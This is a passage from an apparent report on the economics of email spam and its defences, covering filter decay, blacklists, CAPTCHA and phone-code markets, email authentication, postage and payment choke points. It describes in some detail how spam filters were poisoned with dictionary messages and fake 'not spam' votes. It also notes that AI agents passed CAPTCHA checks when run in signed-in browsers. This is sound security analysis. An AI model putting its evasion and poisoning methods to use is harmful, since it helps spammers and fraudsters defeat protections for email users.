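The filter's performance declined gradually over the years. It missed 2.6% of the phishing from 2015, 0.7% from 2017 and 8.7% from 2025. The share of ordinary spam it missed rose from 4.8% in 2015 to 7.0% in 2025. This is the best evidence here that a filter can keep performing well without retraining, but part of this filter was recent, because its link classifier was trained on phishing addresses from as late as September 2025. The language model alone scored 95.0% on the training collections, 91.8% on the later phishing and 90.9% on the later spam.

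The legitimate half of the test is a bigger problem. It consists entirely of emails that staff at Enron, an energy company, wrote in the early 2000s. Although one of the training collections is also based on Enron mail, the published figures imply that the filter blocked about 6% of these legitimate messages, more than 100 times the rate Google reported for Gmail in 2015.

Bhuthegowda's tests on real spam have the same weakness. A classifier trained on spam from 2000 became much less accurate after 2001, while classifiers trained on spam from 2005, 2010 or 2015 remained quite accurate on every other year. The archive has little spam from 2000, which may explain the first result. The legitimate mail again came from Enron, and the names "dave" and "daren" were among the strongest signs that a message was legitimate. A classifier that has learned to recognise Enron's mail will still recognise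 it however much spam changes.

### Which figures allow a comparison over time

*Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) names two biases that invalidate many published detection results. Temporal bias arises when some of the training data is newer than the test data, so the classifier learns from data that would not yet exist in real use. Many tests of spam filters introduce this bias by mixing messages from all years and splitting them at random. Spatial bias arises when the test contains an unrealistic proportion of malicious messages.

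The share of blocked messages that are actually phishing depends heavily on how much of the mail is phishing. In Berjawi and colleagues' phishing test, half the messages were phishing, and about 95% of the messages their filter blocked were phishing. If only a fifth of the mail were phishing, the same error rates would lower this to 81%, so nearly one blocked message in five would be legitimate.

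Providers' figures come from real mail in its real proportions, but providers rarely measure the same thing twice. In 2015 Google reported what share of the average Gmail inbox was spam. If four in five incoming messages were spam, that share would mean a catch rate of about 99.975%. More recently, Google reported blocking over 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. That figure is a lower limit, so the filter could be slightly worse than in 2015, or better. Inbox figures also improve when people send less spam, even if the filter stays the same. *Is Email Business Dying?*, by Wang, Irani and Pu, discusses a report that the spam business was dying because spam volume was falling.

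These figures cannot show a small trend, but they rule out a collapse. If Gmail's catch rate had fallen from 99.9% to 95%, fifty times as much spam would reach its users. The recorded cases of decay involve classifiers that nobody updated, or old versions of a filter after newer ones came out. Gmail's figures cover its whole filter, including its checks on senders, and engineers and users' reports keep that filter up to date.

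A fair comparison of a filter's performance over time would use the share of spam it misses at a fixed false positive rate, measured on spam and legitimate mail from the same weeks. A provider could also keep a frozen copy of its classifier and run it on the same mail as the current one. The difference between their errors would show how much worse the filter would be without retraining.

### Poisoning the training data

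Retraining also lets spammers influence the classifier, and filter makers argued early on about how serious this was. In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, Graham-Cumming (2006) examines the claim that random words in spam can ruin a Bayesian filter. The filtering company Postini had warned that such words also cause false positives once users report the messages.

In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues report the Berkeley experiments that poisoned SpamBayes in 2008. They imagined an organisation that regularly retrains its filter on all the mail its staff receive. The attacker can write the body of an email but can't control all of its technical headers, and the filter always trains on the attacker's messages with the correct label, spam. Each message contains tens of thousands of words, either a whole English dictionary or the 90,000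 most common words on Usenet.

When SpamBayes was trained on 10,000 messages, half of them spam, adding about 100 Usenet attack messages was enough to make it misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. The attack made up only 1% of the messages but a much larger share of the words. At 2% of the messages, it contained over six times as many words as all the original mail.

A small number of poisoned messages can have a large effect because words typical of legitimate mail rarely appear in spam. Suppose "invoice" appears in 5% of legitimate messages and in 25 of 5,000 spam messages. Its weight in a naive Bayes filter is −2.3. If 101 poisoned messages also contain it, the count rises to 126 and the weight to −0.7. A legitimate email with ten such words then scores 16 points higher, enough to send almost any message to the junk folder.

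Nelson and colleagues also tried a narrower attack, in which a company wants to stop a customer from seeing a competitor's bid. It sends the customer spam full of words the bid is likely to contain, such as the competitor's name and products. When the attacker sent 300 messages and correctly guessed 30% of the target's words, the filter changed its decision on 60% of the targeted emails. This attack is easier to explain economically than the broad one, because a broad attack that makes people switch off their filter benefits every spammer who mails them, though only one paid for it.

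Scale partly protects large providers from the broad attack. Gmail blocks about 14 billion spam messages a day, so an attacker would have to send roughly 140 million dictionary-length messages a day to make up 1% of that spam.

One defence that Nelson and colleagues tested measures how training on each message changes the filter's errors. The program trains on 20 messages with and without the suspect one, compares the errors on 50 others, and does this for five different samples. Every dictionary message made the filter lose at least 6.8 more legitimate messages on average, compared with at most 4.4 for ordinary spam. A limit between these values caught all the dictionary messages and rejected no ordinary spam. But the defence failed against the narrow attack, because the damage appears only when the competitor's bid arrives. It also requires ten small training runs per message, which would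 take a large provider a lot of computing.

Their other defence recalculates the thresholds from recent mail, on the theory that poisoning raises the scores of both spam and legitimate mail. With this defence, the filter classified no legitimate messages as spam. But it marked nearly all the spam as "unsure", SpamBayes's third category, even when the attack made up just 1% of the mail, so users would still have had to sort it themselves.

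### Fake "not spam" votes

A spammer would rather get one campaign delivered than break the filter for everyone, and false user votes can help get that campaign through. In *Spam or ham?* (2011), Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues studied fraudulent "not spam" reports in webmail and found that spammers used bots to control large collections of hijacked accounts. If enough accounts vote that a message is legitimate, the filter may learn to deliver it.

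Spammers have few honest votes to outweigh, since 94% of Yahoo's users never marked anything as spam. Yahoo also found that 63% of "not spam" votes came from accounts that never voted "spam", and it identified 1.1 million such accounts. Repeatedly moving messages out of the junk folder without ever reporting one is stranger than simply never reporting spam, though some cautious users surely do this.

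In 2010, Microsoft sued Boris Mizhen and others over what it believed to be one of the largest spam attacks on Hotmail (Scarrow, 2010, *Using All the Tools at Our Disposal to Stop Spam Scams*). It alleged that the defendants had opened millions of Hotmail accounts and hired people to mark their spam as legitimate. According to Virus Bulletin (2010), an associate of Mizhen argued that the messages were not spam because so many users had moved them to their inboxes. Mizhen had agreed to pay Microsoft $2 million to settle an earlier lawsuit over spam to Hotmail users.

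The delay formula shows why such votes can be worth buying. In the example above, the new variant puts 50,000 messages an hour into inboxes. If 6% of recipients ever report spam, and one in ten of these reports this message, the filter receives 300 reports an hour. Suppose each fake vote cancels one real report. The spammer then needs 1,800 fake votes to keep the variant reaching inboxes for six hours instead of one, and earns an extra $450.

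Accounts for this purpose can be very cheap. Microsoft describes a group in Vietnam that created about 750 million fraudulent Microsoft accounts for sale and earned millions of dollars. Even if the group earned $10 million, it made only 1.3 cents per account created. At that price, 1,800 accounts would cost $24, and at ten times that price they would still cost less than the extra income.

A provider can give less weight to votes from accounts that are new or have only ever voted "not spam". Spammers can respond by having their accounts report some spam too, but reporting other people's spam improves the training data for the filter they are trying to evade. The lower weight also gives an honest new user less influence on the filter when they move a real message out of the junk folder.

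Recent experiments suggest wrong labels remain the main danger, though none attacked a deployed spam filter. *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication* (2025) describes attacks that try to make a text-message classifier treat a chosen word as a sign of legitimate messages. For the word "send", the attack deleted 7 of the 39 spam messages that contained it. An outsider normally cannot delete a provider's training data, but a fake "not spam" vote can have a similar effect because it moves a message from the spam examples to the legitimate ones.

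*Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines* (2026) tests a malware detector that keeps learning from newly submitted files. When slightly altered malicious files labelled as harmless made up less than 3% of the data, the detector found only 86% of malware. Its performance remained stable when such files were labelled correctly. A group of models that screened the new data removed 95.6% of the most heavily altered files but also 15.5% of the clean data. In a spam filter, a check like this would probably reject unfamiliar messages most often, including honest reports of a new variant, so the variant would keep earning $90 an hour.

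## Signals that cost spammers money to fake

A spammer can replace "meeting" with "agenda" for free. But sending the message also requires a machine with an internet address, and often a domain or an email account, all of which the spammer has to buy, steal or build up. Filters therefore came to rely on who sends a message and how, as well as on its wording.

Suppose that mail from a trusted sender has an inbox rate of 5%, while the same mail from an unknown sender has a rate of 0.5%. In the invented pill campaign, where each message in an inbox earns $0.002, trust is then worth $0.00009 per message sent, or $90 per million. Faking it pays if

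cost of faking the signal < messages sent before the filter stops trusting it × increase in d × r × m

A spammer who pays $9 to fake a good reputation has to send 100,000 messages with it to break even. If the filter detects the fake after 10,000, the spammer has earned 90 cents. An honest shop can pay the same $9 and send a million newsletters over ten years, at less than a thousandth of a cent each. A signal like this stays useful as long as faking it costs spammers more than it earns them, and the expense is negligible for honest senders.

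### Blacklists and replaceable machines

A receiving server sees the IP address of the machine that connects to it before any of the message arrives. A spammer can't invent an address, because the server's replies would go to the wrong place. In 2011 Yahoo used blacklists of IP addresses to reject 80% of the mail sent to it, so its classifier had to process only the rest.

*"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (Laurie and Clayton, 2004), a paper about requiring senders to use computer time, reports that so many networks blocked spammers' own machines that spammers sent much of their spam through badly run machines belonging to strangers. On a typical day in June 2004, one blacklist contained 2.6 million entries for machines that would relay anybody's traffic. Viruses gave spammers access to more machines, and one of them, MyDoom, infected about one in 85 customers of a large British internet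 provider.

Most of Cutwail's bots were blacklisted within six hours of coming online, and its operators kept replacing them. Six hours were often enough to make a bot worth its price. The hijacked machines that the British provider detected sent an average of 21,000 emails a day, or about 5,250 in six hours. At the 2010 price of 1 to 13 cents per infected computer, replacing machines every six hours adds only $2 to $25 per million messages. If blacklists caught each machine within an hour, replacements would add $11 to $149, and the upper end of that range exceeds the $90 that trust is worth in the invented campaign.

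Blacklists were also much less effective against Cutwail than the Yahoo figure suggests. They caused 17% of its failed deliveries, blocking about 12% of all the messages it tried to send. The Yahoo and Cutwail figures cover different mail and different years, but a botnet that constantly replaces its machines should evade blacklists more often than the average sender.

Blacklists are hardest to use against servers that also carry a lot of legitimate mail. A company that blocked Gmail's servers would lose messages from its customers, so an account at a large free provider lets a spammer send from servers that few companies will block.

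### CAPTCHAs and the people who solve them

Spammers wanted thousands of free accounts, so providers tried to make sure a person was opening each one. A CAPTCHA is a test, such as reading distorted letters, meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. It takes an honest user a few seconds.

A spam filter usually has the harder job, because it has to recognise each new disguise that spammers invent. CAPTCHAs reversed this by making spammers' software recognise new puzzles that websites invent. In *Re: CAPTCHAs*, Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues (2010) calculated that a program costing $10,000 to write would have to solve 20 million puzzles before it was cheaper than paying people 50 cents per thousand. At 30% accuracy, that would take over 65 million attempts, and websites changed their puzzles long before then. After somebody published a program that solved up to 30% of the puzzles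 from reCAPTCHA, a widely used service, reCAPTCHA replaced them within six weeks.

So spammers hired people to solve the puzzles instead. The researchers bought solutions from eight services and also signed up as workers. Advertisements in 2007 offered workers as much as $10 per thousand puzzles. By mid-2009 a typical offer was $1, and in 2010 it was 75 cents, as recruiters moved from Eastern Europe to Bangladesh, China, India and Vietnam. Customers usually paid $1 to $2 per thousand, though one service charged $20. Most services got 86% to 89% of their answers right, with a median wait of 14 seconds.

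Changing the puzzle did not stop paid solvers for long. In December 2009 Microsoft introduced a test on one of its sites that asked users to pick out the cats from pictures of cats and dogs. Five weeks later a solving service offered to solve these tests for $4 per thousand, twice its normal price, and it got 46.5% of them right.

Motoyama and colleagues argued that a CAPTCHA should be judged as a small fee. Based on the Storm study, they estimated that a pharmacy message earned about $0.00001, so at $1 per thousand puzzles, a spammer recovers the cost of a new account's CAPTCHA after about 100 messages. If the provider closes the account sooner, the spammer loses money. *Cheap CAPTCHA Solving Changes the Security Game*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, similarly treats the value of CAPTCHAs as an empirical question that depends on whether a fee of $0.002 deters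 enough abuse.

The fee for solving CAPTCHAs has not risen since 2009. *Broken Gates* (Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues, 2026) lists seven solving services that charge between 10 cents and $5 per thousand. AIMultiple reports that one large service charges 50 cents to $1 per thousand for ordinary picture puzzles, the closest match to the CAPTCHAs of 2009.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found in *COGNITION* that commercial AI models could also solve many types of puzzle, for less than 10 cents per puzzle. That could still be several times the price of human labour, and six types cost far more. *Robot Visions* (2026) reports a solver made of free image-recognition models that runs on the user's own computer. It passed 92.6% of reCAPTCHA sessions with no charge per puzzle. The developer's $10,000 used to protect websites, but it matters much less when the solver is free and was not built for one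 particular puzzle.

Many websites have stopped relying on puzzles. The third version of reCAPTCHA shows none and scores each visit from 0 to 1 based on the browser, the account and past behaviour. Ousat and colleagues found it on about two thirds of the sites where they detected a system of this kind. On the researchers' own test pages, the solving services passed all the puzzle-based checks but only 23% of the third version's checks. AI agents that had failed could pass once the researchers ran them in an ordinary Chrome browser signed in to an established Google account. The same account then worked for one agent after another at no measurable extra cost per attempt. Spammers therefore have to buy or steal an account with a history instead of buying solved puzzles.

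### Phone numbers and old accounts

Accounts cost spammers more when the provider also requires a code sent to a phone number. Around 2010 Google began requiring this of suspicious new users, such as people who opened several accounts from one IP address. Motoyama and colleagues heard that Gmail accounts, which had sold for $8 per thousand, became hard to find at any price. Most honest users avoided the trouble because only suspicious new users had to supply a number.

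Phone checks gave rise to a market in which vendors own banks of SIM cards and sell the verification codes sent to them. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a paper in *Science*, tracks the prices of these codes for more than 500 platforms. A code sent to an American number cost an average of 26 cents in the year to July 2025, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025). Vendors can use one SIM card for hundreds of platforms, so they can spread the card's cost over many sales.

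When the researchers tried to open American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with codes from one large vendor and over 90% of the time with codes from another, largely because platforms have learned to recognise virtual numbers. At 26 cents a code without refunds, each working account therefore costs $1.24 with the first vendor and at most 29 cents with the second.

Ready-made accounts cost more. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* (2026) surveyed shops that openly sell them and found one selling Gmail accounts from about $1.37 and another charging $9 for a new X account and $20 for an old one. Sellers get old accounts by leaving new ones unused for months or by stealing them from their owners. These are asking prices from shops that may not be honest, and bulk buyers may pay far less. The Vietnamese group that sold fraudulent Microsoft accounts seems to have earned only a cent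 or so for each one it created.

The next table shows how many messages a spammer must send using each purchase to recover its cost. The third column uses the invented campaign, in which trust is worth $90 per million messages, and the last uses the estimate of $10 per million from the Storm study.

| Purchase | Price | Messages, invented campaign | Messages, Storm's income |
|---|---|---|---|
| One solved CAPTCHA at $1 per thousand | $0.001 | 11 | 100 |
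| Phone code, United States | $0.26 | 2,900 | 26,000 |
| Gmail account, one shop's lowest price | $1.37 | 15,200 | 137,000 |
| Phone code, Japan | $4.93 | 54,800 | 493,000 |

The last column is probably too high, because mail from a webmail account reaches more inboxes than Storm's did. Still, the table shows that a pill seller whose accounts last for 500 messages could not afford even the American code. One researcher told The Star (2025) that the cost of phone codes is "absolutely trivial", which is true for someone who wants a few hundred accounts for political propaganda but not for the pill seller.

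### What SPF, DKIM and DMARC prove

SMTP does not check the "From" line, so without further checks a spammer could use a bank's good reputation for free, and the bank would suffer for the spam. Three standards prevent most of this forgery.

With SPF, a domain's owner publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail, and the receiving server checks whether the machine connecting to it is on the list. The receiving server uses the domain in the return address for undeliverable mail, which readers rarely see. With DKIM, the sending server adds a cryptographic signature, and the receiving server checks the signature against a key that the signing domain has published. DMARC connects these checks to the "From" line and lets the domain's owner ask other servers to junk or reject messages that fail.

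| Standard | What a pass proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| SPF | The domain in the return address allows this server to send its mail | Whether the "From" line is genuine |
| DKIM | Someone with the signing domain's key signed the message, and the signed parts are unchanged | Whether that domain is the one in the "From" line |
| DMARC | The domain in the "From" line matches one that passed SPF or DKIM | Whether the domain's owner is honest |

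Passing SPF, DKIM and DMARC doesn't prove that a message is wanted or true. If a bank uses example-bank.com, a phisher can register example-bank-payments.com, publish the right records and pass all three checks. The phisher can also use the bank's name, or a manager's, as the display name, because the standards check only the domain.

The standards give each domain its own track record. The phisher's new domain starts without a reputation, and whatever its owner sends counts against that domain instead of the bank's. Some of Google's reports to senders about their mail cover only messages with a DKIM signature.

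### The payroll fraud of June 2026

On 1 June 2026, somebody sent fraudulent emails to more than 67,000 people at over 42,000 organisations, nearly all in the United States, in less than three hours. Microsoft describes two versions. In one, a supposed sales executive asked for a list of customers with unpaid bills. In the other, a supposed chief executive asked the payroll department to send the executive's salary to a new bank account. The sender only wanted a reply, so neither version contained a malicious link or attachment for a filter to find. Each message loaded a tiny tracking image from an Amazon address, though, which showed the sender who had opened it.

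The messages came from a Slovak domain and went out through Amazon's bulk email service. They passed SPF, and their DKIM signature matched the domain in the "From" line, which is enough to pass DMARC. The executive's name was false, but none of the three standards covers names. Blacklisting Amazon's servers would have been little help, since they also send mail for honest businesses.

If the domain, the Amazon account and the preparation cost $500, and one diverted salary is worth $2,000, a single victim among the 67,000 recipients would yield a $1,500 profit. The sender would break even with one victim per 268,000 messages. The pill seller would earn about $6 from a mailing of that size if trust raised its inbox rate by 4.5 percentage points. Setting up authentication is therefore a much smaller obstacle to payroll fraud than to pill spam.

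Two weeks later, another campaign targeted more than 107,000 people at nearly 19,000 organisations with a fake staff update that led to malware. The emails went out through a mail service run by the security company Barracuda and also passed DKIM. Microsoft detected 7.6 billion phishing emails that quarter, so these two campaigns are too small to show how common authenticated fraud is.

### Rules for bulk senders

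In October 2023 Google and Yahoo announced that they would require senders to authenticate their email, and the rules took effect in February 2024, according to WizStatus' *Gmail and Yahoo Email Requirements 2026* (2025). Gmail now requires every sender to use SPF or DKIM. Senders of 5,000 or more messages a day to personal accounts need both, plus DMARC and one-click unsubscribe. MailReach's *What are Gmail Sender Guidelines?* adds that senders should keep spam complaints below 0.1% of their messages, and that 0.3% is the hard limit. Microsoft has since adopted similar rules. By June 2026 all three providers were rejecting unauthenticated bulk mail instead of delaying it, according to Digital Applied's *Email Deliverability in 2026* (2026).

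A spammer can stay under the daily limit by using many domains. If the invented campaign sent all 100 million messages to Gmail, it would need about 20,000 domains that each lasted one day. At $2 per domain, that would cost $40,000, four times the campaign's income at an inbox rate of 5%. If each domain lasted 30 days, the campaign would need only about 670, at a cost of about $1,300. The limit therefore does little to deter spammers unless Gmail also detects bad domains quickly.

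The complaint limit helps with that. In the earlier example of fake votes, six in every thousand recipients reported the spam, twice the hard limit. A spammer could halve that rate by sending an equal number of messages to accounts that never complain. Suppose the spammer buys 1,000 such accounts at $1.37 each, and each mailing puts 50,000 messages into real inboxes and earns $100. The spammer would need 14 mailings to recover the price of the accounts, and a thousand mailboxes that keep receiving mail from the same unknown domain would look suspicious well before then.

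Delays also hurt spammers more than honest senders. Spam Resource (2026) summarises Google's advice to a sender whose mail Gmail is holding back: stop for 15 minutes, send one test message, then stay below the earlier volume for 24 hours. A shop can send its newsletter a day late, but a spammer whose new way of evading the filter works for only six hours cannot wait that long.

The amount of spam the rules have prevented is harder to measure. That would require comparing how much spam reached inboxes before and after February 2024, adjusting for changes in how much people sent. A drop in unauthenticated mail would not be enough evidence, because the spammers in both June campaigns had authenticated theirs. The rules also affect honest senders. Warmy, which sells email delivery help, estimates that one in eight marketing emails that people signed up for misses the visible inbox in 2026. There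 is no comparable figure from before the rules, and recipients ignoring newsletters may contribute as much as missing authentication records. Gmail also tracks whether people read a sender's mail, according to Spam Resource's *ISP Deliverability Guide* (2024).

### Making the sender's computer work

With all these signals, a filter still has to decide how much weight to give a sender's reputation. A more direct approach is to make every message use some of the sender's resources. In 1992 Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor suggested using computer time. The sender's machine has to solve a puzzle for each message, and the recipient's machine can check the answer almost instantly.

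In the best-known version, Adam Back's hashcash, the sender combines the recipient's address, the time and a number it chooses. A standard formula turns this text into an unpredictable string of binary digits, and the sender keeps trying new numbers until the string starts with enough zeros. Finding a string that starts with 20 zeros takes about a million attempts on average, and each additional zero doubles the work. Since the text contains the address and the time, a spammer cannot reuse an answer for another recipient or save it for later.

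Laurie and Clayton calculated how hard the puzzle would have to be to make spamming unprofitable. They estimated that a spammer's computer costs about $1 a day to run. At a price of 0.005 cents per message, the spammer has to send 20,000 messages a day to cover that, so the puzzle would have to take more than 4.3 seconds. But requiring a puzzle would reduce the supply of spam, and the price per message could return to the 0.1 cents spammers once charged. A spammer who also wants to earn $1 a day from each machine would then need to send only 2,000 messages, and the puzzle would have to take 43 seconds.

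Stolen machines require an even harder puzzle. If spammers control a million infected computers and the aim is to reduce spam to 1% of the volume of legitimate mail, each machine may send only 250 messages a day:

time per puzzle = 86,400 seconds in a day / 250 messages = 346 seconds

The average honest machine sent about 60 messages a day, not counting mailing lists, so a limit of 250 would be about four times the average. In a day's records for about 50,000 customers of the British provider, only 1.56% sent more than four times the average. But many people switch on their computer shortly before they write, which leaves little time to solve puzzles, while a spammer's machine can solve them all night. Measured by the hour, the limits would have delayed between 5% and 13% of legitimate senders.

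This is an argument against requiring the same amount of computation from every sender. Back replied that senders could do the work only the first time they write to somebody. Laurie (2004) conceded that this might change the calculation but said it would add many complications. Gardner-Stephen, in *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange*, proposed setting puzzles only for mail that a filter suspects. Suppose a filter suspects 97% of spam and one legitimate message in a thousand, and each puzzle takes 346 seconds to solve. Honest senders then spend an average of a third of a second per message, while spammers spend 336 seconds. An honest sender whose message is wrongly suspected loses about six minutes of computer time instead of the message.

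But a spammer whose disguise gets past the classifier also avoids the puzzle, so this scheme depends on the signal that is cheapest to fake. Botnets are also a problem, and CircleID's *Another Try at Proof-of-Work e-Postage Email* objects to a similar proposal from 2006 because a spammer with infected machines uses other people's computer time.

### Postage and refundable bonds

Postage has an advantage over puzzles because somebody receives the payment, while the computer time spent on a puzzle is lost. Very low postage would also have stopped most pill spam. Storm needed 12.4 million messages per sale, so postage of one cent per message would have cost it $124,000 for each sale. Even a thousandth of a cent would have cost $124, more than double the $50 margin. At that rate, somebody who sends 100 emails a day would pay a tenth of a cent a day.

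Such small payments are hard to collect across thousands of mail systems, and larger ones add up quickly. Laurie and Clayton estimated that charging one cent per message would cost senders $91 billion a year, more than four times Rao and Reiley's later estimate of what spam costs society. A one-cent charge also would not deter the hypothetical payroll fraud, which earns about three cents per message if one recipient in 67,000 falls for it.

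In 2004, Loder and colleagues proposed a refundable payment called the attention bond. A stranger who writes to you puts up a small sum, which you may keep if the message wasted your time. Suppose the bond is 5 cents, and recipients keep it for 1% of honest messages and 60% of spam. Honest senders then pay an average of 0.05 cents per message, and spammers pay 3 cents. The recipient decides what counts as spam, so the scheme doesn't need a classifier. It also gives advertisers a reason to write only to people likely to be interested.

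Rao and Reiley object that bonds would reward account theft. A thief who takes over an account can post bonds with its owner's money. If the account holds $20, the thief can send 400 messages even if every recipient keeps the bond. The thief could also send those messages to their own accounts and keep the bonds, taking the owner's money without advertising anything. A bond high enough to deter payroll fraud would make each account a more attractive target.

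### Text messages as a comparison

Nobody has charged postage for email on a large scale, but phone companies have long charged for text messages. Less than 1% of texts were spam in the United States, where they were expensive to send, compared with about 30%, by one estimate, in China, where they were cheap.

The difference is in the direction the economics predicts, but this is not a controlled test. The two countries also have different phone companies, laws and filters, and people may have counted spam differently in each. If American phone companies blocked more spam before anyone could count it, the share would be lower there even at the same price.

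More recently, the phone verification codes needed for fake accounts cost an average of $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, against 26 cents in the United States, 10 cents in Britain and 8 cents in Russia. The University of Cambridge team attributes the high prices to expensive SIM cards and photo identification rules, and one of its members thinks they probably reduce abuse. However, these prices don't measure the amount of spam, and buyers can often avoid a high price by registering accounts in another country. For example, a Facebook account registered in Russia can post about an American election without most readers noticing where it was registered.

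Using a cheaper foreign number is harder on WhatsApp and Telegram, where other users can see the phone number and its country code. In the month before national elections, the price of a verification code for a local number rose an average of 15% for WhatsApp and 12% for Telegram. The researchers found no link between prices and elections for Facebook or Instagram. A high local price is therefore more likely to deter abuse where recipients can see the number's country.

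A change within one country would be a better test than a comparison between two. In April 2025 Britain became the first European country to pass a law against SIM farms. If the law raises the price of British codes and prices elsewhere stay the same, researchers can check whether abuse from British numbers falls.

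## Cutting off the money and the infrastructure

Authentication, phone codes and postage make it more expensive to get past a filter. Defenders can also discourage spammers by making it less profitable. A message in an inbox earns nothing until the recipient opens a web page and a payment goes through, and the spammer depends on other companies to host the page and process the payment. In the invented pill campaign, the value of evasion is $9,000. If the shop's bank rejected half of the card payments, that value would fall to $4,500 and the break-even inbox rate would double to 3%, with no change to the classifier.

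### One sale from message to parcel

On 27 October 2010, the Grum botnet delivered an email with a picture of pills and their prices. *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011) traced what a purchase from it involved. The link pointed to a domain registered nine days earlier with a Russian registrar, a company that sells domain names. A computer in China looked up the domain's numerical address, and a machine in Brazil served the web page, a shop called Pharmacy Express. The shop belonged to Mailien, an affiliate programme based in Russia. The checkout page came from Turkey, the payment went to a bank in Azerbaijan, and ten days later the pills arrived in a padded envelope from Chennai, India.

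The researchers wanted to know which of these suppliers many sellers shared. They collected 968.9 million web addresses from spam sent between August and October 2010, and their software visited the domains behind 98% of them. They identified 45 affiliate programmes and shop brands that sold drugs, counterfeit software or imitation luxury goods, which together accounted for 38% of the addresses. Then they tried to place 120 orders. Banks authorised 76 of the payments and completed 56, and 49 products arrived. The company that issued the researchers' cards told them which bank received each payment.

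Just three banks handled the payments for over 95% of the goods, weighted by how much spam advertised them rather than how much people bought. This figure assumes that all of a programme's shops used the same bank, which the test purchases confirmed with two exceptions.

### What makes a supplier a choke point

Other parts of the trade were concentrated too. A single registrar, NauNet, had sold almost 40% of the advertised domains, and the parcels came from only 13 suppliers. But a seller who lost one of these could easily find another. A choke point is a resource that spammers need, that few suppliers offer and that is slow or costly to replace. The damage from cutting it off is

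loss = cost of the replacement + income per day × days until the replacement works

By this measure, the resources differed greatly in 2010:

| Resource | Possible suppliers | Cost of replacement | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web host | Thousands of companies, millions of infected computers | From $30 a month, or a few cents per infected computer | Almost none |
| Domain name | About 900 registrars | Under $1 in bulk | Minutes |
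| Account for card payments | The few banks that knowingly accept such shops | Setup fees and any money the old bank keeps | Five days to several weeks |

RX-Promotion, whose ledgers later leaked, took in about $22,600 a day in mid-2010. Two weeks without a bank would have cost it about $316,000 in sales. Banks that accept risky merchants also commonly hold back 10% of the merchants' takings for 90 to 180 days to cover refunds and fines, which would have put another $203,000 to $406,000 of RX-Promotion's money at risk. Losing a domain would have cost it a dollar and a few minutes of sales at one of its shops, which used more than 10,000 domains.

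Levchenko and colleagues suggested that American banks refuse certain kinds of card payment to the banks that served these shops. A few test purchases would keep the list of banks current, and the list could change faster than a programme could open a new account. The researchers kept buying for four months after the study and saw only one new bank, but at that time nobody was putting much pressure on the old ones.

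### Complaints to the card networks

The pressure came from companies whose products the shops were counterfeiting. A company would buy something from a shop and complain to Visa, which could identify the shop's bank. If the bank did not dispute the complaint, it had to prevent further sales of this kind or face rising fines (Krebs on Security, 2012). Drug companies, software companies and members of an anti-counterfeiting coalition made complaints, some using the researchers' test purchases. Microsoft began complaining in November 2011, according to Savage (2013), a member of the research team.

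In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) tried to place 676 orders with 40 programmes over two years to measure the effect, and 429 succeeded. They also obtained records of about 170 complaints, and in all but a handful of cases the account named disappeared within 30 days. The next table compares 48 accounts that went out of use after a complaint with 185 that did so without one.

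| The programme's next successful order | After a complaint | Without a complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 5 (10%) | 67 (36%) |
| Went through a different bank | 33 (69%) | 84 (45%) |
| There was none | 10 (21%) | 34 (18%) |

Complaints usually forced a programme to change banks, but across both trades combined they hardly affected how often it lost card payments completely. The results differed by trade. Among software sellers, no further order succeeded for 6 of the 16 accounts with complaints and 8 of the 44 without. Among pharmacies, the counts were 4 of 32 and 26 of 141, so complaints did not make a complete loss more likely. McCoy and colleagues think the software campaign worked better because the company behind it targeted every programme and every new account.

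Sellers' announcements support this. In late November 2011, OEMPay, an affiliate programme for software sales, told its affiliates that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for another. Somebody wrote on a Russian forum that "the sun is setting on the OEM era", OEM being the trade's name for counterfeit software. But complaints did not cause all of the disruption, because a Latvian bank that several of these programmes used was caught up in an unrelated banking crisis at about the same time.

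The software sellers had relied on just four banks, but as they looked for new ones after November 2011, their payments gradually spread to eleven more. The number of banks that sellers use when they are under no pressure is therefore a poor guide to how many would take their business. Each move was still expensive. A programme could forfeit more than $1 million that its old bank had held back, while the purchase that led to the complaint cost a few tens of dollars.

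### Merchants build a filter of their own

A complaint requires a test purchase to connect the shop with its bank, so the programmes tried to recognise test buyers. Fourteen pharmacy programmes telephoned customers to confirm their orders. Others asked for scans of a driving licence, a card statement or a prescription, or refused cards from issuers that the researchers had used. By 2016, according to McCoy (2016), the companies processing these payments were sharing blacklists of suspected test buyers.

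The merchants now had the same problem as the operator of a spam filter, because every check that stopped investigators also turned away real customers. After one programme began demanding photo identification from new buyers, an affiliate complained that only about 10% of orders were going through. With the same loss of orders, the value of evasion in the invented pill campaign would fall from $9,000 to $900, and the spammer would need an inbox rate of 15% to break even. The 10% figure comes from one angry affiliate, but even a much smaller loss of orders would matter in a business with such low conversion rates.

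Some programmes found ways to avoid complaints without questioning their customers. Only a trademark's owner could complain about its misuse, so two software sellers kept their bank accounts by dropping the complaining company's products. Pharmacies began to sell "sildenafil" instead of Viagra, although many buyers would not know that name.

Programmes also lied to the card networks about what they sold. In 2010 about 10% of pharmacy payments carried the wrong code for the type of business, and by mid-2012 almost 70% did. One software seller ran its payments through the account of a Spanish car rental agency. Such accounts tended not to last, because many banks closed them as soon as they found out, without waiting for a trademark owner to complain.

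### Three takedowns

Others have attacked the computers and domains that spammers and phishers use. The main risk is displacement, the move of abuse to another channel, supplier or method after somebody blocks one. Three well-documented cases had very different results:

| Target | Immediate effect | Later development | Possible displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| McColo, hosting company, November 2008 | Spam fell by about 70% | Spam regained its old volume in about four months | Spammers rebuilt their botnets |
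| Rustock, botnet, March 2011 | Spam fell by about a third | 74% fewer infected addresses after six months | Bagle became the most active botnet |
| Tycoon2FA, phishing service, March 2026 | Activity fell to a quarter for two days | Linked email in June was 92% below its late 2025 average | No service of similar size by June |

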